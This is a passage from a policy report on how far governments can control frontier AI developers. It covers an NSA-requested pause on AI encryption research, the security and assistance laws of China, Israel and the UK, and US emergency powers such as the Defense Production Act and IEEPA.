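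But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could benefit from keeping a weakness secret. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer. Until they finish, an agency that understood the weakness might be able to read their messages. It could also record encrypted messages now and read them later, even after the senders upgrade. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that nobody outside the NSA knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

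This objection applies most strongly to letting the NSA see discoveries before other agencies. If developers reported each discovery to NIST, CISA and the NSA at the same time, the civilian agencies could press for repairs. The companies reported to CAISI as well as the NSA, which was closer to this arrangement than the proposed rule appears to be.

Researchers also doubt that restrictions would work. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) summarises objections that experts made to Reuters. Developers employ researchers from many countries, and a clearance rule would probably bar foreign staff even from work they had started. Foreign competitors would continue the research. Soghoian said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that both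 major companies and independent experts thought the controls would damage national security.

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated by the pause and feared it would help Chinese developers catch up. Some experts estimated that the best Chinese models were only about 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese developers were working on the same problems, a pause that began in October would have erased much of that lead by December. However, a general lead in AI may not extend to cryptography, where progress also depends on how much computing power and expertise a developer assigns to it.

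The joint statement contains the same disagreement. It cites Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore endorsed an argument against restricting research while reportedly pausing their own. They may have opposed a permanent restriction but accepted a short delay so that others could repair their systems.

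### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Reuters said a clearance rule could be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. Until 1996 the United States regulated most strong encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him.

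The government also tried to keep a way into encrypted calls. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting phone calls. Government agencies would hold copies of the keys. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could bypass the part that gave the government access. Few people bought the phones. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and federal judges found that the licensing rules violated free speech. The government relaxed most of its export rules in 2000.

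Export controls on encryption software failed largely because many people could write it, foreign companies could sell it, and online businesses needed it. The NSA's task in 2026 is easier in one respect, because only a few companies have the most capable models and the computing power to run them at length. The agency can reach most of the relevant American researchers by talking to three or four firms. Those firms have also been willing to cooperate, whereas software companies fought the export rules for years.

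An older case more closely resembles the pause. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers while designing what became the government's Data Encryption Standard. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed in 1994 that IBM had kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA. Academic researchers did not publish it until about 1990, so a company and an agency had kept a mathematical discovery quiet for some 16 years, which partly answers Soghoian.

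The IBM case also shows both sides of the NSA's work. IBM used the secret to make the standard resistant to the attack, which protected everyone who relied on it. But according to a 1978 Senate committee report, the NSA also convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough. The shorter key made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key.

A similar secret would probably not last 16 years now. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that other developers with comparable models could do the same. A pause might still help by giving organisations a few extra months to upgrade.

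### How far this supports the control claim

The NSA influenced what developers researched and what they told the public, even though it did not hold their model weights, vet their whole staff or guard their buildings. A developer that refuses security help to stay independent may therefore gain less independence than it expects, because the government can influence it in other ways, such as through contracts, expertise and the executives' wish to avoid blame for a disaster.

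The episode is weaker evidence that protection causes control, because the NSA had provided little of the protection that critics worry about. Testing may have made it easier for the NSA to influence the companies, since they were already discussing unreleased models with the government when they reported their progress. But even without the June order, they would have had good reason to report a weakness in the internet's encryption, because researchers commonly warn those affected before publishing a serious flaw.

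A company's compliance doesn't prove that officials forced it. All three companies depend on the encryption that their models might have helped to break, so they may have had their own reasons to comply. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February and was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it paused its research in October. It may have paused because it agreed with the NSA about the danger, or because it wanted to avoid a second dispute with the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. Its researchers' frustration is consistent with either explanation. The evidence of coercion would be much clearer if a company had openly refused and then suffered for it.

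Fear of theft complicates the link between security and control more than critics usually suggest, because weak security can invite government control just as government protection can. Officials worried about theft partly because developers secure their own systems, and the leading ones admit that they can't keep out the strongest states. Better protection, including help from the NSA, would have weakened that reason for a pause, but it would not have removed the government's interest in protecting American communications or reading foreign ones.

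Compulsory clearances would change AI developers' relationship with the government more than anything the NSA is known to have obtained so far. A company that voluntarily pauses research can resume when its executives think the danger has passed. If the law required every researcher in the field to hold a clearance, the company could resume only with people the government had approved, and the courts would seldom review a decision to refuse a clearance.

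## What do China, Israel and the United Kingdom require of technology firms?

The NSA mostly made requests of AI developers in 2026, but officials in China, Israel and the United Kingdom can give technology firms binding orders, some to protect the firms' own systems and others to help the state. In each country, whether partnership gives the government control depends on what a firm must do to secure itself, what help it gets, what officials may demand in return, and who can refuse or review the demand.

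### China's security duties and its duty to assist

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, covers any company that owns or runs a computer network, which includes every AI developer in the country. A company must make a named person responsible for security, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. It must also follow a graded protection scheme supervised by the Ministry of Public Security, the national police.

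Under this scheme, the company sorts each of its systems into one of five levels according to the harm an attack on it would do. The levels range from 1, for systems whose failure would hurt only the company and its users, to 5, for systems whose failure would do exceptional damage to national security. The company registers systems at level 2 and above with the police, and an approved assessor tests level 3 systems every year.

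The Chinese levels look like RAND's, but they grade a system by the damage its loss would cause, while RAND's grade it by the attackers it can stop. A developer could therefore pass China's level 3 assessment and still have defences that a foreign intelligence service could defeat.

CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, sends companies warnings and helps them handle incidents. Officials also organise drills and technical support for operators of critical infrastructure. On paper, the Cybersecurity Law forbids officials to use what they learn while protecting networks for anything but cybersecurity.

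The same law requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 goes further by requiring all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Anyone who obstructs the work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

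Lawyers disagree about how much the phrase "in accordance with the law" limits this duty. In 2018, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, commissioned an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that no Chinese law let the government force manufacturers to plant back doors in their products. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, argued in 2019 that the opinion was unpersuasive because Chinese law puts few meaningful limits on what security agencies can ask.

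Clarke's argument is stronger, because a limit on officials' powers does little for a company that can't get anyone to enforce it. Neither law requires a judge to approve a request for help. A company can sue over an ordinary fine, but the Supreme People's Court told judges in 2018 not to hear suits over what police and state security agencies do under the criminal procedure law. No Chinese company has publicly challenged a demand from an intelligence agency.

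China controls which AI products reach the public through separate rules, in force since August 2023. Before offering a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These rules mostly concern content, and they apply even to developers that have never received any help against foreign hackers.

### Where reported software flaws go

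In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued a rule on software flaws, and it took effect that September. A company that makes software or network equipment must report any flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Outside researchers may not give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

Most companies need more than two days to write and distribute a fix, so the ministry regularly learns of flaws that attackers could still use. If a Chinese AI developer's model found hundreds of flaws in the developer's own products, the developer would have to report all of them to the ministry within two days.

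In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with CNCERT, which runs its own database. Organisations with access to that database included a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency; Topsec, a contractor to the Chinese military; and a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that works on attack methods.

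Microsoft's annual security report for 2022 noted that Chinese hackers had used more previously unknown flaws over the preceding year, and judged that this probably reflected the rule's first year in force. The inference rests on timing, and other changes could explain the rise. Since 2018, for example, China had discouraged its researchers from entering foreign hacking contests, where they used to reveal flaws to the manufacturers.

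An older Chinese database, run by the Ministry of State Security, gives more direct evidence that intelligence officers have handled such reports for their own purposes. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that the database was slow to publish some of the most dangerous flaws, including ones that Chinese hackers were using. When the company checked again in 2018, someone had changed the publication dates of at least 267 entries, which hid the delay.

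These findings show that intelligence officers can see reported flaws and have a motive to use them. No public evidence links a particular attack to a flaw learned from a company's report. Even so, after hackers in China exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in July 2025, the company stopped giving sample attack code to security partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government.

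Alibaba's experience suggests how Chinese officials treat a company that reports a software flaw elsewhere first. In November 2021, an engineer at its cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the internet's software uses, and followed the usual practice of telling the foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later and suspended Alibaba's cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The penalty was mild, but it gave other Chinese companies a reason to tell the ministry about flaws early.

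### Limits on Chinese AI researchers

People who know algorithmic secrets can reveal them when they travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive to gain leverage over China. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip to officials afterwards.

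The Journal described this as guidance, not a ban. A month later The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff. The employer was enforcing the limit, and outsiders could not tell whether officials had asked it to. China's state secrets law would permit formal restrictions, since it requires people with access to state secrets to get approval before leaving the country and keeps them under limits for a time after they change jobs.

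An American developer could ask its researchers to report foreign trips, as companies with defence contracts already do. But it would have trouble holding their passports, and an employee who objected could sue or join a competitor. A Chinese researcher who objects has fewer options. Travel limits probably protect secrets, but they also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues and may deter people who could work elsewhere.

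### Israel's list of protected bodies

Israel's 1998 law on security in public bodies covers only the organisations named in its schedules, which include private companies that run important infrastructure. Each organisation must appoint a security officer, who follows instructions from the police, the Shin Bet (Israel's domestic security service) or the National Cyber Directorate. Officials can inspect the organisation to check that it complies.

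The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, supervised the country's most important computer systems from 2002. In 2016 parliament moved most of that work to a civilian authority that later became part of the National Cyber Directorate, in the prime minister's office. Electricity companies therefore take their security instructions from a civilian body, but telecoms companies still take theirs from the Shin Bet, which runs spies.

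Most Israeli technology firms, including AI start-ups, are not on the list. They do not have to follow the directorate's guidance, but they can phone its emergency centre for help at any hour if they are attacked.

The Shin Bet's power to demand data comes from a different statute, passed in 2002. Under secret rules that the prime minister sets, phone companies must give the agency records of who contacted whom and where each phone was. The head of the Shin Bet approves the use of these records without a judge's approval, and periodically reports on this use to the prime minister, the attorney general and a Knesset committee.

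The public learned how extensive this collection was in March 2020, when the government used it to trace people who had been near someone with Covid-19. A lawyer, civil rights groups and the journalists' union took the government to the High Court, which ruled in April that the tracing could continue only if the Knesset passed a law authorizing it. The Knesset did so, and in March 2021 the court restricted the tracing further. The phone companies that handed over the records did not bring the case. A company may be reluctant to sue an intelligence agency that supervises it, so court review can depend on outsiders learning about the collection.

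After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel extended its powers to many more private firms. That November, a group calling itself Cyber Toufan broke into Signature-IT, which hosted websites for other companies, and published data from dozens of its customers. The government issued emergency regulations for digital service and hosting companies, and the Knesset replaced them with a temporary law in December. These rules let officials from the National Cyber Directorate, the Shin Bet and the defence ministry's security department give such companies binding instructions for dealing with a severe attack.

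Another temporary measure let the army and the Shin Bet enter private computers that control security cameras, without the owner's consent, to stop an enemy from watching through the cameras. The access an officer needs to shut out Hamas also lets the officer look through the camera, and the owner has to trust that the officer won't.

The Knesset has extended the law on digital services, but Israel still had no permanent cyber law in early 2026 despite several drafts since 2018. Some of the strongest opposition came from inside the government. In 2017 senior officials of the Shin Bet, the Mossad, the army and the defence ministry wrote to the prime minister that an early version gave the civilian cyber authority too much power and could harm their operations. Privacy advocates objected that the 2018 draft would have let the directorate collect data from companies and give them orders without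 enough supervision. In the meantime officials have relied on powers that the Knesset granted quickly in wartime and has to keep renewing.

### Britain's security laws

The United Kingdom's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires phone and internet companies to identify and reduce the risks of security compromises, and to prepare for them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its turnover. Ministers can also forbid equipment from particular suppliers. In 2022 they ordered 35 companies to remove Huawei's products from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

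The Act's definition of "security compromise" excludes anything done under Britain's surveillance laws. Parliament did this so that a company's duty to protect its network would not interfere with its duty to assist officials, which is in a different statute. A phone company must therefore close every opening that a foreign spy might use, except those that British officials have lawfully required it to keep.

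A pending UK bill would regulate more of the companies that AI developers depend on. The existing rules, from 2018, cover essential services such as energy and health, as well as cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe the government's plan to add data centres and firms that manage other companies' computer systems. Under the 2018 rules, regulators received only 13, 12 and 22 incident reports in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

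Regulated organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller one within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would also have to report significant breaches that had not disrupted any service. That change matters for AI because model weights can be copied without disrupting a service. The reports would go to the sector's regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

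The NCSC also provides much of the help. It handled 429 incidents in the year before September 2025, of which 204 were nationally significant, up from 89 a year earlier. AI developers can also work with the government's AI Security Institute. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He also said that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own systems.

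The bill's most forceful provision lets a minister give a regulated company a direction when a breach, or the threat of one, puts national security at risk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives the example of a state's hackers hiding in an essential service's network. The minister could order the company to look for and remove them. The minister could also give a direction about suspected data theft that had not affected the service.

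As introduced in November 2025, the bill requires a direction to be necessary and proportionate, and the minister must normally consult the company and give reasons. But the minister can skip the consultation or withhold the reasons where national security requires it, and can forbid the company to reveal that the direction exists. If the direction conflicts with another regulatory duty, the minister can suspend that duty. Inspectors can enter the company's British premises, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of its turnover, whichever is higher.

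The bill, whose stated purpose is protection, also requires a company under a direction to get the minister's approval before appointing an outside expert to help it comply. The minister may consult a list of experts that GCHQ publishes. This keeps incompetent or compromised consultants out of a sensitive investigation, but it also gives the government a say in who works inside the company's systems.

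Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026) records that Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, had asked whether some parliamentary mechanism could scrutinise directions redacted from public view. The minister had answered "Yes", but Spencer raised the matter again at a later sitting.

The government broadened the bill in October 2026 with an amendment on AI. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and punish companies that refuse. A developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith also complains that the government introduced the amendment so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it.

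The complaint about timing is fair, but Parliament would have another chance to examine the details. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. The bill's limits on inspections could also matter for foreign developers. Under the original text, inspectors could demand documents stored abroad but could not enter premises or examine equipment there.

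Foreign developers can also stay out of the British market. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own, and cites GovAI research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US. The figure shows that companies are willing to keep products out of the country, though not that British regulation caused the delays. The Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December.

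The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives UK ministers control over who owns an AI company. Buyers must notify the government before they take more than a quarter of the shares in certain companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Ministers can impose conditions on a deal, block it, or in some cases undo it up to five years later. They could now examine a purchase like Google's 2014 acquisition of the London developer DeepMind, which predated the Act.

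The Act covers ideas as well as companies. The first deal ministers blocked, in July 2022, would have licensed vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester to a Beijing company. Buyers can challenge such orders in court, but judges have deferred to ministers. LetterOne, an investment company ordered to sell a British broadband firm, lost its High Court challenge in 2024.

### The secret order to Apple

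Britain's best-known demand on a technology company came under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A technical capability notice under that Act works as follows.

1. The home secretary, the minister for policing and domestic security, decides that a notice is necessary and proportionate.
2. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it.
3. The company has to build or keep the ability to provide data, which can include removing encryption that it has applied itself. It may not reveal the notice without permission.
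4. Officials still need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data.

A company can ask the home secretary to review the notice, and can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance powers. Since Parliament amended the Act in 2024, a company that asks for a review must not make changes during the review that would reduce the access officials already have.

The notice to Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of its iCloud storage service. The feature keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple can't read their files even if it is served with a warrant. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February 2025, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users that month. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the withdrawal appears to have been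 Apple's way of complying.

Apple also took the government to the tribunal. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal put a hearing on its public list without naming the parties, and in April 2025 it ruled that the public could know who was suing and what the case was about. Privacy International and Liberty, two campaign groups, filed their own complaint with two other claimants, which Privacy International describes in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

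American politicians then pressured Britain. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. But the Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and that the US government was no longer pressing the UK to back down. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

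The tribunal's judgment of 19 November 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) describes the government's tight control over what Apple could say. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general, but had expressly forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The judges heard part of the case in public, part without the campaign groups, and another part without even Apple. In that last part, a lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal presented the arguments of those excluded.

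The UK government argued that confirming the notice would damage national security. The tribunal disagreed and stated that Apple had received one. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. According to Martin, the judges found that adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation that they could not learn elsewhere.

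This was only a partial victory for Apple. The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal will probably not hear arguments about whether it is lawful until the first half of 2027. British users still can't turn the feature on, although users elsewhere could as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The ruling on secrecy also depended heavily on leaks. If a smaller company received a notice and no newspaper found out, the tribunal's reasoning would be much less useful to it in seeking to speak publicly.

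The government defended the notice with an argument similar to the Pentagon's in its dispute with Anthropic. A spokesperson told Martin that elected governments and independent judges must make decisions about public safety, and that these should not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies". The argument is stronger in Britain in that a judge has to approve a notice before it takes effect, but weaker in that the notice is meant to stay secret.

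### Does the security duty or the review make the difference?

The table sets the three systems side by side.

| | China | Israel | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a firm must do to secure itself | Grade its systems, keep logs, report flaws in its products within 48 hours | Follow official instructions if the law lists it; hosting firms also do so during a severe attack | Telecoms and essential services manage risks; the bill would add data centres and faster reports |
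| Help it gets | Warnings, drills and incident response | Instructions for listed firms, an emergency centre for everyone | NCSC advice and incident response, tests of AI models |
| What the state may demand | Help with intelligence work and police investigations | Phone records, action against attacks | Access to data under a notice and warrant, changes to a deal; the bill would add security directions |
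| Who can refuse or review | No judge approves in advance, and no company has publicly challenged an intelligence demand | The High Court, usually after the event | A judge approves notices in advance; a tribunal and the courts review afterwards |
| Protection and compulsion in one law? | Yes, in the Cybersecurity Law | Mostly separate | Mostly separate, but the bill combines them |
| In one agency? | Yes, in the police, and intelligence officers see reported flaws | Yes for telecoms, largely no for other listed firms | Partly: GCHQ advises firms through the NCSC and uses intercepted data, while ministers issue the orders |

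Ordinary security duties are fairly similar in all three countries, where companies may have to assess risks, accept inspections and quickly report problems to the government. These duties alone can't explain why a company in London can take an intelligence-related demand to a tribunal but a company in Beijing, in practice, can't.

Britain and Israel can legally compel technology firms without a partnership, so putting protection and compulsion in different laws does less to limit government control than critics of partnership might hope. The Home Office issued its notice to Apple under a surveillance statute. Apple had not first accepted security help that made it dependent on the government, and refusing all advice from the NCSC would not have protected it. The Shin Bet's access to Israeli phone records likewise comes from its own statute, and would continue if another agency supervised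 the phone companies' security.

The choice of agency matters more when the security duty itself produces information useful for spying, and China's 48-hour reporting rule is the clearest example. Intelligence officers don't have to demand anything from a company if another ministry passes them the flaws the company has already reported. Even independent courts would struggle to correct this, because the company would rarely learn that anyone had misused its report, and officers can exploit a flaw within days. Requiring companies to report only after a fix is available, or to a body that can't share with intelligence agencies, would remove most of the danger without relying on courts.

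Courts seem to matter most when officials make an identifiable demand that someone can contest. Israeli judges made the government get the Knesset's permission for phone tracking, and British judges refused to let the government keep the Apple case secret. China also differs from Israel and Britain in its ruling party, its press and the freedom of its companies to leave, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from courts. Apple also had bargaining power outside the tribunal, because it could withdraw a feature from one country and still sell phones there, and because it had the support of a foreign government that Britain did not want to offend.

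For AI developers, the timing of review matters as much as its independence. If Apple wins in 2027, it can switch its feature back on for British users the same day. A developer that had to hand over a copy of its model weights before a ruling would gain much less from winning, because a judge could order officials to delete it but could not easily check that no other copies remained.

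## Could a government take control anyway through emergency powers?

If the American government could seize or direct a frontier developer's systems whenever it chose, a developer that refused help with security would stay independent only until officials wanted something from it. In the meantime, it would be more exposed to foreign spies. Partnership doesn't cause a loss of independence that would have happened anyway, so this argument, if it works, defeats most of the claim that partnership gives governments control.

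In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard (2026), a former engineer at a frontier developer, assumes that when the stakes are high enough, the government can rewrite the law, invoke emergency powers or take property, so the exact wording of today's statutes matters little. But to take control this way, officials must also be able to use these powers effectively against a company that has kept them out.

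### The Defense Production Act

Officials would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* recalls that Senator Phil Gramm once called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". Under Title I, the president can issue an order without declaring an emergency, and needs only to consider it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control the general distribution of a material on the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

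In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act. The government can require a company to fill government orders for an existing product before anyone else's. It can also make a company accept new contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Agencies routinely use the first power. They have barely used allocation since the Korean War, when they rationed metals such as aluminium and copper, although Trump and Biden both redirected medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

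The government could easily defend an order to serve the Pentagon first. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to order Anthropic to supply Claude without its usage limits, and whether the government could defend that order is much less certain. The government would argue that the model was the same and only the contract had changed, while Anthropic would argue that it sold no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the order might violate the company's freedom of speech.

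Whether the Act covers a demand for model weights also depends on what the company already sells. Federal rules let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Frontier developers mostly sell access to their models, not copies of them, so a developer that had never let its weights leave its own machines would have a good argument for refusing. OpenAI would have a weaker one, because it has already installed a model on a government supercomputer at Los Alamos. Cooperation can therefore make a later demand easier to enforce, even if nobody intended it to.

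Title I does not mention stopping research, but officials could nearly halt it by allocating a developer's data centre capacity to other work. To get information, they would use Title VII, which lets the government require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. President Biden's 2023 order used Title VII to make developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Biden had no authority for parts of the order. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, was more favourable to using the Act for AI but suggested keeping the allocation power for emergencies.

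Refusing a Title I order can be a crime. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which judges can sometimes do within days. He also points out that the threat of an order may be enough, because a company that can't predict how a court would rule may prefer to settle.

The Act is due to expire within days, on 11 December 2026. A stopgap law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) extended it from 30 September. On 3 December, Senate leaders were trying to combine another stopgap with the annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). During a lapse, agencies can't award new contracts with priority status, though they can arguably still place priority orders under some existing ones, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects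 on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains. A lapse would be unreliable protection for a developer, because Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, by the count of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The group also counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, but the one that began in October 2025 was over by the end of November.

A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but allow Title I to be used only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Since presidents declare national emergencies themselves, the change would make using Title I more conspicuous but not much harder.

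### Emergency economic powers and communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies when the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Theft by a foreign intelligence service could easily meet that test. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has any interest. Officials have read "any interest" broadly, and some developers have foreign investors. For example, Japan's SoftBank has invested in OpenAI.

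The Act is best suited to keeping models away from foreigners, a use Massey (2025) examines. A president could try to stop a developer from serving particular foreign customers or sending its weights to a data centre abroad. Officials can also freeze an American organisation's property while they investigate it, as the Treasury did to KindHearts, an Ohio charity, in 2006. A freeze could halt a developer's work within days, although a judge ruled in 2009 that the government should have obtained a warrant before freezing KindHearts' property.

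Taking the weights would be much harder under this Act. It allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners who took part. It also exempts "informational materials", and that exemption helped TikTok persuade a judge to block restrictions on its app in 2020. A developer could argue that weights qualify too, though the exemption does not cover some export-controlled technology. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in early 2026, when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

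Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest American law comes to a general power to shut down communications networks. If the president proclaims a war or threat of war, the government can close facilities for wire communication, remove their equipment or run them itself, but it must compensate the owners. In other emergencies, such as a public disaster, it can take similar action against radio stations. The government closed amateur radio stations after Pearl Harbor, but no president has used the section against the internet.

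A cable that connects a data centre to its customers seems to be a wire communication facility, but a machine that runs an AI model may not be one. Officials could therefore probably cut off a public service without stopping the company from training its next model. Cutting the cable would hardly affect an isolated network of the kind SL5 requires. The section also gives officials no clear right to copy files from equipment they take over.

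*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranked the Defense Production Act and the 1977 Act among the most promising powers for overseeing frontier AI, and this part of the Communications Act among the less promising. Two advocacy groups nevertheless recommended both the 1977 Act and the Communications Act in a report, for AI systems that pose emergency threats, according to Axios' *How agencies can regulate AI without new powers* (2024).

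### Secrecy orders and nuclear secrets

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If a defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received one for an encryption device. He protested publicly, and officials withdrew the order within a few months.

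AI developers can avoid patent secrecy orders by not applying for patents, and they usually keep their best training methods as trade secrets anyway. An order also only stops the inventor from disclosing the invention. It can't make a company stop training a model or give the government a copy.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is much stricter. It restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 a judge used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material. The Act doesn't cover AI research as such, but it might cover information contained in a model that could explain bomb design.

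Congress could copy the rule for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but argue that Congress has to grant the authority. They also warn that such a rule would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so a law restricting weights would be easier to defend than one restricting algorithms.

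A born-secret rule for AI would give officials more lasting power over developers than any of the emergency statutes. Nobody could work in the restricted field without government permission, and the rule would continue after the emergency that prompted it.

### Taking property and paying for it

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The government can condemn land quickly. An agency with authority to acquire a site files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the price, and the government immediately owns the site. The owner can dispute the amount afterwards. Officials could acquire a data centre this way without the company's consent.

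No general statute lets the government requisition model weights, or any other property except land, in peacetime. Title II of the Defense Production Act originally granted such a power, but Congress let it expire in 1953.

Under an older law, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and can seize and run the plant of a company that refuses to make them. This power has no expiry date and goes further than anything in Title I. But Congress wrote it for factories, and government lawyers would have to argue that a general-purpose AI model counts as an article made exclusively for the military.

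Having to pay compensation might restrain officials, since Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February. A single copy of a model should cost less, but it is hard to say how a court would price something the owner could keep using. The Supreme Court has recognised trade secrets as property since 1984, and Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that even a rule forcing developers to reveal trade secrets to the public could violate the Constitution. But payment would not restore a developer's independence, because officials would still have the model.

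The table compares what each power could compel, assuming its trigger had been met.

| Power | Priority service | Halt | Disclosure to officials | Transfer of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Indirectly, by reallocating computing power | Yes | Disputed |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | No | Foreign dealings, possibly a freeze | Records for an investigation | Probably not |
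| Communications Act, section 706 | For communications, in wartime | Outside connections | No | Probably not |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | No | Patent applications only | No |
| A born-secret law for AI | If Congress wrote it in | Yes, for anyone without permission | If Congress wrote it in | If Congress wrote it in |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | Yes, for military articles | By taking over the site | No | Disputed |
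| Condemnation | No | By taking the site | No | Needs a new statute |

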